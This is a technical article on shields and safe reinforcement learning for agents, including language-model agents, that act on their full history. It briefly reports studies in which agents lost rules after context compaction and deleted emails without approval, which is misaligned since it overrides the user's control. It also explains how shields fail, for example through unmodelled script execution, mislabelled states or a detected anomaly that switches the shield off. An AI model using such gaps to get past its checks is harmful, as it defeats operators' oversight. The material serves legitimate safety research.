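# Safety guarantees from shielding and safe reinforcement learning when the policy reads its whole history

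## What do shields and safe reinforcement learning promise, and what is the Markov property?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent picks an action, its environment changes, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it learns a way of acting that earns a high total reward. Nothing in this procedure keeps it from taking disastrous actions, during training or after. Safe reinforcement learning covers methods that try to prevent such actions, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into three families. The first designs the reward so that safe behaviour earns more. The second adds a separate quantity, called a cost, and requires it to stay below a limit. The third uses a component called a shield to block unsafe actions when the agent proposes them.

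*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to add a shield to a learning agent. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or check the action the agent has chosen and replace it if it is unsafe. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a model of the environment and a statement of what counts as unsafe. The method is tempting for agents built on language models because it works with almost any learning algorithm, or with a finished program that no longer learns.

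Many of the proofs for shielding and safe reinforcement learning concern Markov decision processes, models in which the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. A language-model agent, however, works from a long transcript of commands and outputs, which may not be enough to determine the true state of its environment.

### States, actions and histories

Suppose an agent manages files on a server and may delete a certain directory only after the backup tool has confirmed a backup. The relevant commands are *work* (anything harmless), *back up*, *delete* and *restore*. The *back up* command writes an intact copy with probability 0.9 and a useless, damaged one otherwise, leaving any earlier copy alone. It then prints "backup confirmed" or "backup failed". For now, assume the message is always right. The harm to avoid is losing the data, which happens when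 the directory disappears while no intact copy exists.

Each state in this example is a pair that specifies whether the directory is present and whether an intact copy exists. From (present, no copy), *back up* leads to (present, copy) with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing. From the same state, *delete* leads to (gone, no copy), which is the unsafe state.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a table of transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, usually with a reward attached. The Markov property is the claim that this table is enough:

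$$\Pr(S_{t+1}=s'\mid S_0,A_0,\dots,S_t=s,A_t=a)=P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The Markov property holds when, given the current state and action, the rest of the past adds no information about the next state. Whether it holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the modeller drops the copy from the pair above and records only whether the directory is present, the property fails, because the effect of a deletion then depends on whether a backup ran an hour ago.

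The history at step $t$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, $h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$. In an MDP, the observation $o_t$ is the state itself. A policy $\pi(a\mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and a memoryless policy uses only the current state. Textbooks mostly use memoryless policies because, in an MDP, the best memoryless policy does as well as the best policy that uses the whole history. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) repeats this reason in its definitions. The result justifies searching only among memoryless policies for the best one, but it doesn't help someone guard an existing agent that may be far from optimal and bases its choices on the whole history.

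Often the agent cannot observe the state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, keeps the Markov property for the hidden state and adds observations that merely hint at it. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, write the one-step formula as

$$\Pr(S_{t+1},O_{t+1}\mid S_{0:t},O_{0:t},A_{0:t})=P(S_{t+1},O_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t).$$

The file server becomes a POMDP with one change. Let the tool print "backup confirmed" after every intact copy, but also after one damaged copy in five. After a first backup and a confirmation, the probability that the copy is intact is

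$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1\times 0.2}\approx 0.978,$$

so about one confirmation in 46 is false, and the agent has no way to tell which. That 0.978 is an entry in what the literature calls the belief, the probability of each hidden state given the history and a model.

### Five promises

Published guarantees differ a good deal in what they offer. Write $U$ for the set of unsafe states. The promises examined here are these:

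1. The agent never reaches an unsafe state, whatever policy it follows behind the shield.
2. The probability of reaching one within an episode stays within a risk budget $\nu$: $\Pr^\pi(\text{reach } U)\le \nu$.
3. The expected total cost stays below a limit $d$: $\mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(S_t,A_t)\big]\le d$, where $c$ is the cost of a step and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. This is the constraint in a constrained MDP.
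4. From logged episodes of one policy, an analyst can estimate how often another policy would do harm, with a margin of error, before anyone runs it.
5. One of the first three promises already holds while the agent is still learning. This is safe exploration, and Alshiekh and colleagues note that avoiding every undesirable state during exploration takes knowledge from outside the learning process.

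The first guarantee is by far the strongest, but it is unattainable in many settings. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that cannot rule out a collision if other aircraft behave erratically enough. The second guarantee seems the natural fallback, but it needs a time limit. If each deletion carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing data, the chance of at least one loss over a thousand deletions is 63%, and it approaches certainty as the run continues. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore often work with a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

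The third promise limits only the average cost, so a rare catastrophe can still satisfy it. If cost is the number of files lost, a limit averaging one file per episode permits an agent that deletes a thousand-file directory in one episode out of a thousand.

All five guarantees also depend on a model or on assumptions about data. If a model treats a dangerous state as harmless, a shield computed from it will let the agent enter that state.

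### Three things that can fail to be Markov

The Markov property can fail for the policy, the shield's model of the environment, or the safety rule, and the consequences for the safety guarantees are very different in each case. The objection that these guarantees "assume the Markov property" and that language-model agents lack it does not distinguish between these cases.

Start with the policy. Suppose the environment is an MDP and the policy uses the entire history. The probability of a history is then a product,

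$$\Pr(h_t)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\,P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k),$$

with $\mu$ the distribution of the starting state. To get the probability of a next state $s'$ after history $h_t$ and action $a$, divide the probability of the longer sequence $(h_t,a,s')$ by that of $(h_t,a)$. Every factor $\pi$ occurs in both and cancels, and what remains is $P(s'\mid s_t,a)$. The agent may delete a directory because of a phrase it read forty thousand words earlier, and the file server is exactly as Markov as before. The thing that does lose the property is the sequence of states with the actions left out, but a shield has the proposed action in front of it.

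In the shielding literature, Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the environment can be modelled as an MDP and that the designer has a sound abstraction of it. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define a shield as a function that takes a history and the agent's proposed choice and returns the choice that goes to the environment. Policies in their framework may be random and may depend on the whole path so far, and the definition of a shield does not depend on which policy is running.

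However, the cancellation holds only if the history contains the full state. A shield usually bases its decisions on a summary, the shield state, which may leave out something that matters. Suppose the shield on the file server receives only a directory listing, so its state is "present" or "gone". One agent always runs a single backup before it deletes, without waiting for the result. A second agent does the same in half of its episodes and skips the backup in the other half. The first agent loses data in 10% of its deletions, and the second in $0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 1=55\%$.

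The shield state and action are the same in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of more than five, so no single transition probability is correct for the shield's table. Any probability an engineer measures depends as much on the agent that produced the data as on the server, and it can be badly wrong for the next agent. This is a real failure of the Markov property, and it threatens guarantees that the first kind of failure does not affect.

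The rule "Delete only after a confirmed backup" needs memory even though the environment is an MDP, because it refers to a past event that may leave no trace in the state. Suppose a nightly job, unknown to the agent, has made an intact copy. The state is then (present, copy), the same as after a successful backup command. Deleting now would lose nothing, but it would break the rule because no confirmation has appeared.

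The memory needed here is a single bit, set to 1 when the first "backup confirmed" appears. With the bit added to the state, the rule becomes a condition on the current state and action. Alshiekh and colleagues do the same for a water tank whose valve, once switched, must keep its setting for at least three seconds. A shield cannot tell from the water level when the valve last moved, so they translate the rule into a small automaton that counts, and include the automaton's state in the shield's state. The construction covers safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. It does not cover "The agent must eventually finish the clean-up", because no finite stretch of idleness proves that the agent will never finish.

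### When is a summary of the history enough?

The repair in both of the harmful cases is to put more of the past into the shield state. How much is enough has a precise answer. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, state the conditions for planning, where the quantity of interest is the reward. For safety, replace the reward with a marker $C_t$ that equals 1 if step $t$ causes harm or breaks the rule. Let $\sigma$ be a function that compresses each history into a summary $Z_t=\sigma(h_t)$. The summary is a sufficient statistic if, for every history $h_t$ and every action $a$,

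$$\Pr(C_t=1\mid h_t,a)=\Pr(C_t=1\mid \sigma(h_t),a),$$
$$\Pr(Z_{t+1}=z'\mid h_t,a)=\Pr(Z_{t+1}=z'\mid \sigma(h_t),a).$$

The first line requires the summary to predict harm as well as the full history does. The second line is the Markov property with the summary in place of the state.

Subramanian and colleagues also give a pair of conditions that together imply the second line and are easier to check. The summary must be updatable from its old value and the newest step, $z_{t+1}=u(z_t,a_t,o_{t+1})$, and it must predict the next observation as well as the full history does. Those two carry the prediction forward as far as one likes. For two steps,

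$$\Pr(o_1,o_2\mid h,a_1,a_2)=\Pr(o_1\mid \sigma(h),a_1)\,\Pr\big(o_2\mid u(\sigma(h),a_1,o_1),a_2\big),$$

and the history enters the right-hand side only through $\sigma(h)$. Repeating the step covers any number of actions fixed in advance.

On the file server with the truthful tool and no nightly job, two bits are sufficient, one for whether the directory is present and one for whether a confirmation has appeared. With the unreliable tool, the summary must also reflect how many confirmations there were. If the tool's errors are independent, the probability that no copy is intact falls from 2.2% after one confirmed backup to about 0.05% after two in a row. Whether a summary is sufficient therefore depends on the environment, and a small change to one tool can break a summary that used to work.

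The complete history is a summary that always satisfies both conditions, because setting $\sigma(h)=h$ turns them into identities. Subramanian and colleagues use this to turn any partially observed system into an MDP whose states are histories, where each action moves the system from $h$ to $h$ extended by that action and the resulting observation. An agent with a full transcript therefore has no Markov problem in the formal sense, but this is less useful than it seems.

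A sufficient history predicts later observations as well as the agent's full record does, but it may not reveal the hidden state. The transcript looks the same after a false "backup confirmed" as after a true one, so a shield that reads all of it still can't remove the 2.2% risk.

The transcript contains the message, but the probabilities used to calculate the 2.2% come from a model of the tool. If the tool confirms half of all damaged copies instead of a fifth, the same transcript implies a risk of $0.05/0.95\approx 5.3\%$. Sufficiency is a statement about the true probabilities, but it does not provide their values. Sinha and Mahajan similarly point out that a learner cannot compute beliefs without a model.

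The conclusion also applies only to complete transcripts. Suppose an agent keeps only its last twenty exchanges, which contain the same harmless work in two runs, but it made a backup at the start of only the first run. If it now issues *restore*, the truthful tool prints that the files are restored in the first run and that no backup exists in the second. The same summary goes with two different predictions, so it lacks the predictive property. Sinha and Mahajan use a finite window of recent observations as their simple counterexample to sufficiency.

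### The transcript of a language-model agent

A language model turns text into a probability distribution over further text. To make an agent of it, a surrounding program writes the history out as a prompt, lets the model continue, and reads an action off the continuation. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, put this into a formula. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\pi(a\mid h_t)=\Pr_{w\sim q(\cdot\mid \mathrm{text}(h_t))}\big[\mathrm{parse}(w)=a\big],$$

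where $q$ is the model's distribution over continuations $w$. This is a history-dependent policy by construction. Step-by-step reasoning and scratchpads change what the text contains or how the program reads the answer, and the result remains a map from histories to actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines the agent in the same way.

Such a policy can also respond to features of the history that have no bearing on the state. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that two histories may imply the same belief and still lead to different actions because they differ in order, length or formatting. They instead show the language model only the belief, which an outside module computes, so the combined system is a memoryless policy over beliefs. This approach requires a model of the environment with a finite list of hidden states, and their guarantee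 no longer holds if the language model sees the raw history.

Papers disagree about whether to call this setting an MDP or a POMDP. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats multi-turn tool use as an MDP whose state is the entire trajectory. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) starts from a POMDP in which the agent acts on its observation history. Both are legitimate, since histories always form an MDP. The choice is also nearly harmless in the first paper, because its tool is a search engine over a fixed copy of Wikipedia and the output depends only on the query. A file server's replies, however, depend on what is on the disk, which other people and programs can change without the change appearing in the transcript.

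In practice the model may not receive the entire history either, because its context window limits how much text it can take in. *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL* (2026) describes a common setup where the prompt holds only the most recent steps, and notes that this context is generally not a sufficient statistic of the hidden state. Coding agents mostly use compaction instead. When the window is nearly full, a model writes a summary, and the agent continues from the summary alone.

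In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested compaction with an instruction similar to the backup rule. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but to wait for the user's approval before deleting any. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in 100 sessions. After compaction and a prompt to continue that gave no permission to delete, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost. When they restated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the loss of the instruction explains much of the problem but not all of it.

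Stronger models drop rules too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks. On one benchmark, the opening prompt set three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two by the tenth. Task scores for the two models with the largest context windows barely changed however early compaction began, so a developer watching the scores would not have noticed the missing rules. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that the agent can reread its progress in files, while the rules existed only in the text that the summary replaced. On the file server, an agent that has lost the record of its backup can test whether the copy restores, but it has no command that would recover a lost rule.

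## Does a shield still hold when the policy remembers everything?

A classical shield aims to keep the agent out of all unsafe states, and engineers can build one without knowing anything about the policy it will guard. Alshiekh and colleagues start from two finite automata, machines that read a sequence of events and move between a fixed number of states. One encodes the safety rule and enters an error state when the agent breaks it. The other, called the abstraction, is a coarse model of the environment that reads the agent's actions and a few observable labels, such as "water level above 99 litres". The abstraction must accept every sequence the real environment can produce, and it may also accept sequences that never occur. Because it tracks only what matters for safety, it can be finite even when the environment has infinitely many states.

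Running the two automata side by side gives a game in which each state pairs a state from one automaton with a state from the other. One player picks the agent's actions, and the other, called the environment, picks what happens next from everything the abstraction permits. The first player wins if the game never enters an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every possible outcome, however unlikely, without assuming that the environment is hostile.

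Write $\mathrm{Post}(g,a)$ for the set of game states that may follow action $a$ in state $g$. Koenighofer and colleagues describe how to find the dangerous states, from which the environment can force harm whatever the agent does. Start with the unsafe states $U$, then keep adding every state in which each available action could lead into the set:

$$D_0=U,\qquad D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\{g:\ \mathrm{Post}(g,a)\cap D_k\neq\emptyset\ \text{ for every action } a\}.$$

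The sets only grow and the game has finitely many states, so at some point a round adds nothing. The states still outside the set form the winning region $W$. In each of them, the shield permits exactly the actions that cannot lead out of it:

$$A_W(g)=\{a:\ \mathrm{Post}(g,a)\subseteq W\}.$$

The backward calculation lets the shield act before any harm is visible. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank, the level must stay below 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and an opened valve must stay open for three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could fill the tank from 94.

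### The winning region of the file server

For the file server with the truthful backup tool, the abstraction is a short table of possible next states:

| State | *work* | *back up* | *delete* | *restore* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (present, no copy) | no change | (present, copy) or no change | (gone, no copy) | no change |
| (present, copy) | no change | no change | (gone, copy) | no change |
| (gone, copy) | no change | no change | no change | (present, copy) |

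The calculation starts with $D_0=\{(\text{gone, no copy})\}$. The first round adds nothing, because *work* is harmless in all three remaining states. These three states are the winning region, and the shield blocks only *delete*, and only when no copy exists. The result would be the same if the tool succeeded 10% of the time instead of 90%.

Now suppose the server also runs a clean-up job that purges backups whose directory no longer exists, and that the job may start just before the agent's next command. From (gone, copy), any command, even *restore*, may come too late. The first round adds (gone, copy) to the dangerous states, and the second round adds nothing. The winning region keeps only the two states where the directory is present, so the shield now blocks every deletion, even though deleting a backed-up directory loses nothing at that moment and even if the clean-up runs only once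 a year. Shields that tolerate some risk try to be less strict.

The shield can use $A_W(g)$ to list the permitted actions in advance or to check the agent's choice afterwards. If the agent submits a ranking of actions, a shield that checks afterwards takes the highest-ranked safe one.

For a language-model agent, whose actions are pieces of text, both arrangements are possible. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates a company's written procedures into a game of this kind and uses it to check the tool calls of an agent that reads its whole history. One version inspects the finished call, withholds it if it is unsafe, and sends the agent an explanation. The other also gives zero probability, while the model is writing, to tokens that would lead only to unsafe calls. This masking treats each argument of a call separately and can let an unsafe combination through, so the second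 version still checks the finished call.

Withholding a call without replacing it is safe only if doing nothing is a permitted action. Doing nothing is permitted on the file server, but not when a water tank is about to run dry.

### Why the policy drops out of the proof

The winning region contains no unsafe state, because the unsafe states were in $D_0$. Every state in the region also has at least one permitted action, because every action from a state with none could lead into the dangerous set, and the procedure would have added that state to the set.

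Let $g_t$ be the true game state at step $t$. Suppose that $g_0\in W$, that the shield knows $g_t$ at every step, and that whatever the environment does after action $a_t$ lies in $\mathrm{Post}(g_t,a_t)$. Then $g_t\in W$ for every $t$, so the agent never reaches an unsafe state. The proof is by induction:

1. At $t=0$ the claim is an assumption.
2. Suppose $g_t\in W$. The agent proposes some action, and the shield executes an action $a_t\in A_W(g_t)$, either the agent's own or a replacement. At least one such action exists.
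3. The next state satisfies $g_{t+1}\in\mathrm{Post}(g_t,a_t)\subseteq W$, by the definition of $A_W$.

The policy appears only in step 2, where it makes a proposal, and the argument works for any proposal. The agent may choose at random, use anything in its history, or deliberately look for a way around the shield. Heck and colleagues state that when the accepted risk is zero, the classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves every policy that was already safe unchanged. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same induction over histories for agents that randomise, in environments where an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set.

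The environment may have a memory too. Suppose the backup tool succeeds 90% of the time on an empty disk and less often as old backups pile up. The transition probabilities then depend on the history, so the process on these game states is no longer an MDP. The proof still holds because *back up* has the same two possible outcomes as before. Alshiekh and colleagues assume an MDP in their framework, but their safety argument uses only the list of possible transitions, so the classical guarantee applies more widely than its usual presentation suggests.

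A shield would also gain nothing from remembering more than the game state. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves that in such games every position is winning for one player or the other. Outside $W$, the environment can therefore force harm against any strategy, including one that uses the full history. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a related result. For each blocked action, they construct an MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far. In that MDP, taking the action creates a non-zero probability of breaking the rule, whatever the agent does afterwards.

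### What the proof takes for granted

The abstraction has to contain every transition that can happen. If an engineer computes the file server's shield from the table above without knowing about the clean-up job, the shield permits deletion once a copy exists. The job can then purge the copy, and the data is lost. The failure comes from a transition missing from $\mathrm{Post}$, not from the policy.

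Such omissions are easy to make when an agent has access to a command line. The agent can write a script that deletes the directory, then run it. If the abstraction treats "run a script" as harmless, the shield will let it pass. The theorem covers a policy with a long memory only if the abstraction has no such gap, and memory makes a gap more dangerous because an agent that has got past the shield once can use the same route again.

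The designer chooses what a shield does after the environment departs from its abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues count every such case as a win for the agent, since a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. Their construction merges these cases into one "paradise state", where the shield permits every action. A single unmodelled event that the shield detects can therefore switch it off for the rest of the run. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking or landing a drone, and an engineer could also attach one to the paradise state.

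The shield must also track the game state correctly. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiment with the Atari game *Seaquest*, the learning agent saw only screen images, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The shielded agent never broke the two safety rules. A shield for a language-model agent rarely has such direct and reliable information.

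In *MENTOR*, a second language model, the labeler, reads free-text tool outputs and assigns each one a label from a short list, and the label determines the next game state. One of the manuals forbids flights for distances under 500 km. If the labeler marks a 400 km trip as longer than 500, the shield moves to the wrong state and permits a forbidden flight. Its later decisions about that trip can be wrong as well, because they build on the same state. (A shield state that omits relevant facts causes a different problem, since it can mislead even when every update is correct.)

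Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded at a task in all five attempts. On a set of banking tasks, the shield that gives text feedback raised this from 37% to 80% for the open-weight model Qwen3, and from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1. On the banking and healthcare tasks together, the best result for any shielded agent was 92%. Not all the remaining failures broke a rule, because an agent also fails if it leaves its task unfinished. But the proof takes the rules and the state tracking as given, and both depend on the models that produce them. Compliance fell when weaker models translated the manual into rules, and open-weight models without extra training performed poorly as the labelers used for state tracking.

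### Memory cannot raise the worst-case probability in an MDP

Suppose now that harm is possible and the transition probabilities are known. One might expect an agent with unlimited memory to be able to do more damage than a memoryless one, by waiting for a rare sequence of events or by spreading a plan over many steps. In an MDP it cannot. Let $V_n(s)$ be the result of this recursion:

$$V_0(s)=\begin{cases}1 & s\in U\\ 0 & s\notin U\end{cases}\qquad V_n(s)=\begin{cases}1 & s\in U\\ \max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s') & s\notin U.\end{cases}$$

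Let $R_n^\pi(h)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$, after history $h$, is in an unsafe state now or reaches one within $n$ more steps. The claim is that $R_n^\pi(h)\le V_n(s)$ for every policy and every history $h$ that ends in state $s$. For $n=0$ the two sides are equal, and for $s\in U$ both are 1. Otherwise, assume the claim for $n-1$ steps and all histories. Then

$$R_n^\pi(h)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R_{n-1}^\pi(h,a,s')\ \le\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s')\ \le\ V_n(s).$$

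The first inequality is the induction assumption. The second holds because the policy's probabilities $\pi(a\mid h)$ add up to 1, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Memory can change only the weights in this average.

Unlike the invariance proof, this one uses the Markov property. Its first equality replaces the probability of $s'$ given the entire history with $P(s'\mid s,a)$. For a language-model agent, that equality has to hold for the full transcript, including the text the engineer left out of the state.

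A policy that picks a maximising action at each step reaches the bound exactly. With a time limit, the policy may need to know how many steps remain. If one action does harm immediately with probability 0.3 and another does harm with probability 0.5 but takes two steps, the worst choice depends on whether one or two steps remain.

Without a time limit, even the step counter is unnecessary. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, define policies on full histories and note that some memoryless, deterministic policy always attains the highest probability of reaching a target. That policy has to choose carefully among the maximising actions, because repeating some of them may never reach the target. On the unshielded file server with no copy, an agent can destroy the data with certainty, so the state has value 1. *Work* returns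 to the same state and so also attains the maximum in the recursion, but an agent that only ever works never loses the data.

The recursion covers a shielded agent if the maximum is taken only over actions that the shield permits. Suppose the file server's shield allows deletion whenever an intact copy exists, and the clean-up job purges an orphaned backup with probability 0.01 before each command. Once the directory is gone, the most dangerous choice is not to restore it, so $V_n(\text{gone, copy})=1-0.99^n$. When the directory and a copy are both present, the most dangerous choice is to delete the directory immediately, so $V_n(\text{present, copy})=1-0.99^{n-1}$ for $n\ge 1$. From the starting state, which has no copy, the recursion gives 7.6% for ten commands. The policy that reaches this figure backs up until it sees a confirmation, deletes the directory, and never restores it. An agent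 that waits for a code word in its transcript before deleting cannot exceed 7.6%.

The bound would fail if the agent could work out the clean-up schedule from the transcript but the state didn't include it, because the agent could then delete just before a clean-up. The shield that blocks all deletions would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the 1% figure.

The two kinds of guarantee coincide when the probability of reaching the target must be zero. Forejt and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the states from which some policy can avoid the target with certainty, and it is the same loop that computes the winning region. It checks only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are.

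### Learning behind a shield

The claim that a learner still finds a good policy behind a shield depends on the Markov property. Alshiekh and colleagues prove it by combining the environment and the shield into a single MDP, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a shield state. Any algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on ordinary MDPs then also does so on this one. The learner must see both parts of the pair, and the shield's way of replacing forbidden actions must not change over time. If the environment's current label already determines the shield state, the learner needs to see only the environment state.

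The file server without the clean-up job shows how learning can fail under a shield. Suppose a completed deletion earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the shield replaces a premature *delete* with *work*. A learner that sees only the directory listing has to settle on one action for "present". It earns nothing if it always backs up, because it never deletes, or if it always tries to delete, because the shield replaces every attempt. A learner that also sees whether a copy exists can back up first and then delete, which earns the full reward. The data is safe in all of these cases, so a broken convergence guarantee need not affect the safety guarantee.

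An agent that reads its whole transcript can find the confirmation there and infer the shield state. Formally, it learns in an MDP whose states are histories. But the standard convergence proofs require the learner to try every action in every state repeatedly, and a long transcript almost never recurs.

Several papers study Q-learning with a non-Markov summary of the history. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) shows that the missing information adds an offset to the usual correction. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves that the estimates can still converge if the process has stable long-run averages. But the resulting policy may be poor. The paper cites a near-optimality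 result for learners that see a finite window of recent observations, which requires that the influence of the distant past fades. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves convergence under a different condition, roughly that histories with the same summary have the same optimal long-run rewards. The Markov property is therefore sufficient but not necessary for successful learning.

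Experiments show the same separation between safety and learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested agents in environments whose state they could not fully see, and only the shielded agents always obeyed the safety rule. Agents learned faster when given an estimate of the hidden state instead of raw observations. Some agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then continued without it, and they still did better than agents that never had one.

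That improvement carries no safety guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of training on an action the shield has replaced, punishing the agent for its unsafe proposal or crediting the proposal with the reward the replacement earned. The final policy may still make unsafe proposals if the agent was punished for them, and an agent that gets credit has no reason to avoid them because the shield replaces each one with a safe action. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

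## Can a shield keep the probability of harm below a limit?

On the file server with the clean-up job, a classical shield forbids all deletions, no matter how rarely the job runs. A shield that tolerates a small risk would be more useful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) introduced one that works from a table.

For every state $s$ and action $a$, the table holds the lowest probability of harm that the agent can still achieve after taking $a$. Call it $v(s,a)$, and let $v^*(s)$ be its value for the safest action in $s$. Given a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1, this "$\delta$-shield" permits the actions with

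$$\delta\, v(s,a)\le v^*(s).$$

At $\delta=1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, at $\delta=0.5$ it also allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and at $\delta=0$ it blocks nothing. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative comparison because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed cut-off would leave the agent with no allowed action.

However, the rule does not limit total risk, and it can be too strict or too lax. On the file server, an agent that never deletes runs no risk, so $v^*$ is 0 before a deletion. The shield then blocks deletion for every $\delta$ above 0, as the classical shield does.

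A shield that permits any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest action by at most a fixed margin, say one percentage point, can still fail to keep the probability of harm below a limit. Suppose again that the clean-up job purges an orphaned backup with probability 0.01 before each command. Deleting and then restoring at once has a risk of 1%, so the shield permits the deletion. With the directory gone, *work* followed by *restore* has a risk of 1.99%, which is 0.99 points above restoring at once, so the shield permits *work* too. The same is true at every later command, so an agent that keeps working will eventually lose the data. Each entry in the table assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but the shield never makes it do so.

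### Why the shield needs a memory

Heck and colleagues give an example in which an agent visits three states in order. In each of the first two, it can take a safe action that leads to the next state, or a risky one that causes harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next state. The third state has only one action, which causes harm with probability 0.1. Suppose the limit is 0.2.

| First state | Second state | Probability of harm |
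|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0.1 |
| risky | safe | $0.1+0.9\times 0.1=0.19$ |
| safe | risky | 0.19 |
| risky | risky | $0.1+0.9\times 0.19=0.271$ |

At most one risky action is acceptable. The $\delta$-shield cannot enforce this limit, because the risky action has the value 0.19 and the safe one 0.1 in both states. Any $\delta$ up to about 0.526 permits the risky action in both states, and any larger $\delta$ blocks it in both.

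A different memoryless shield could permit the risky action in the first state and always block it in the second. That would keep the risk at 0.19, but it would also block an agent that acts safely first and takes its one risk later. To treat both agents correctly, the shield has to permit or block the risky action in the same state depending on what happened before.

The environment here is an ordinary MDP. For the reason given in the previous section, memory cannot help the agent raise the probability of harm above the worst case of 0.271. But the shield needs memory to keep that probability within 0.2 without blocking actions unnecessarily. In classical shielding, by contrast, a shield needs to remember only the game state.

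Heck and colleagues therefore let the shield use the whole history. In their framework, the agent proposes a probability distribution over actions, and the history records both each past action and the distribution behind it. A program wrapped around a language model usually receives only the sampled action. It can treat that action as if the agent had chosen it with certainty, and a shield that keeps every policy within the limit will still keep the risk within it. This works because drawing all of the agent's random numbers in advance would give a deterministic policy for each draw. The shield keeps each of these policies within the limit, so their average is within it too. However, the shield will block some actions that it would allow if it received the distribution. An agent that takes a 30% risk in half of its episodes has a total risk of 15%, but a shield with a 20% limit that receives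 only the sampled action will block that risk.

### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

When the limit on the probability of harm is zero, a classical shield makes every policy safe and does not change policies that are already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield does both.

Their proof translates easily to the file server. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the server assigns the agent to disk A or disk B with equal probability. Neither disk has a backup, so deleting the directory on either is certain to lose data. An agent that deletes only on disk A is safe, because its probability of harm is exactly 0.5, and so is an agent that deletes only on disk B. An agent that deletes on whichever disk it is assigned causes harm with probability 1.

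The shield has to stop this last agent on at least one disk. If it stops the agent on disk A, it also blocks the safe agent that deletes only on A, because the two agents have the same history and proposal at that moment. If it stops the agent on disk B, it likewise blocks the safe agent that deletes only on B.

A limit of 0.5 is far too high for a file server, but the argument doesn't depend on that number. For a limit of 1%, the server could send the agent to these two disks in only 2% of episodes and give it harmless work in the rest.

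The limit applies across all the ways an episode could go, but the shield observes only one of them. Whether a deletion on disk A is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on disk B. The theorem would not apply to a component that could also run the agent on the other branch. If the agent is a language model, the component could in principle do this by giving it an invented transcript from disk B, but the number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

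### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

Heck and colleagues offer two shields that replace the missing information with an assumption. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on every branch the shield doesn't observe. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and let $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ be the probability if the agent makes choice $d$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield adds up the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of getting that far:

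$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_{k+1})-V_{\min}(s_k)\big)\ \le\ \nu-V_{\min}(s_0).$$

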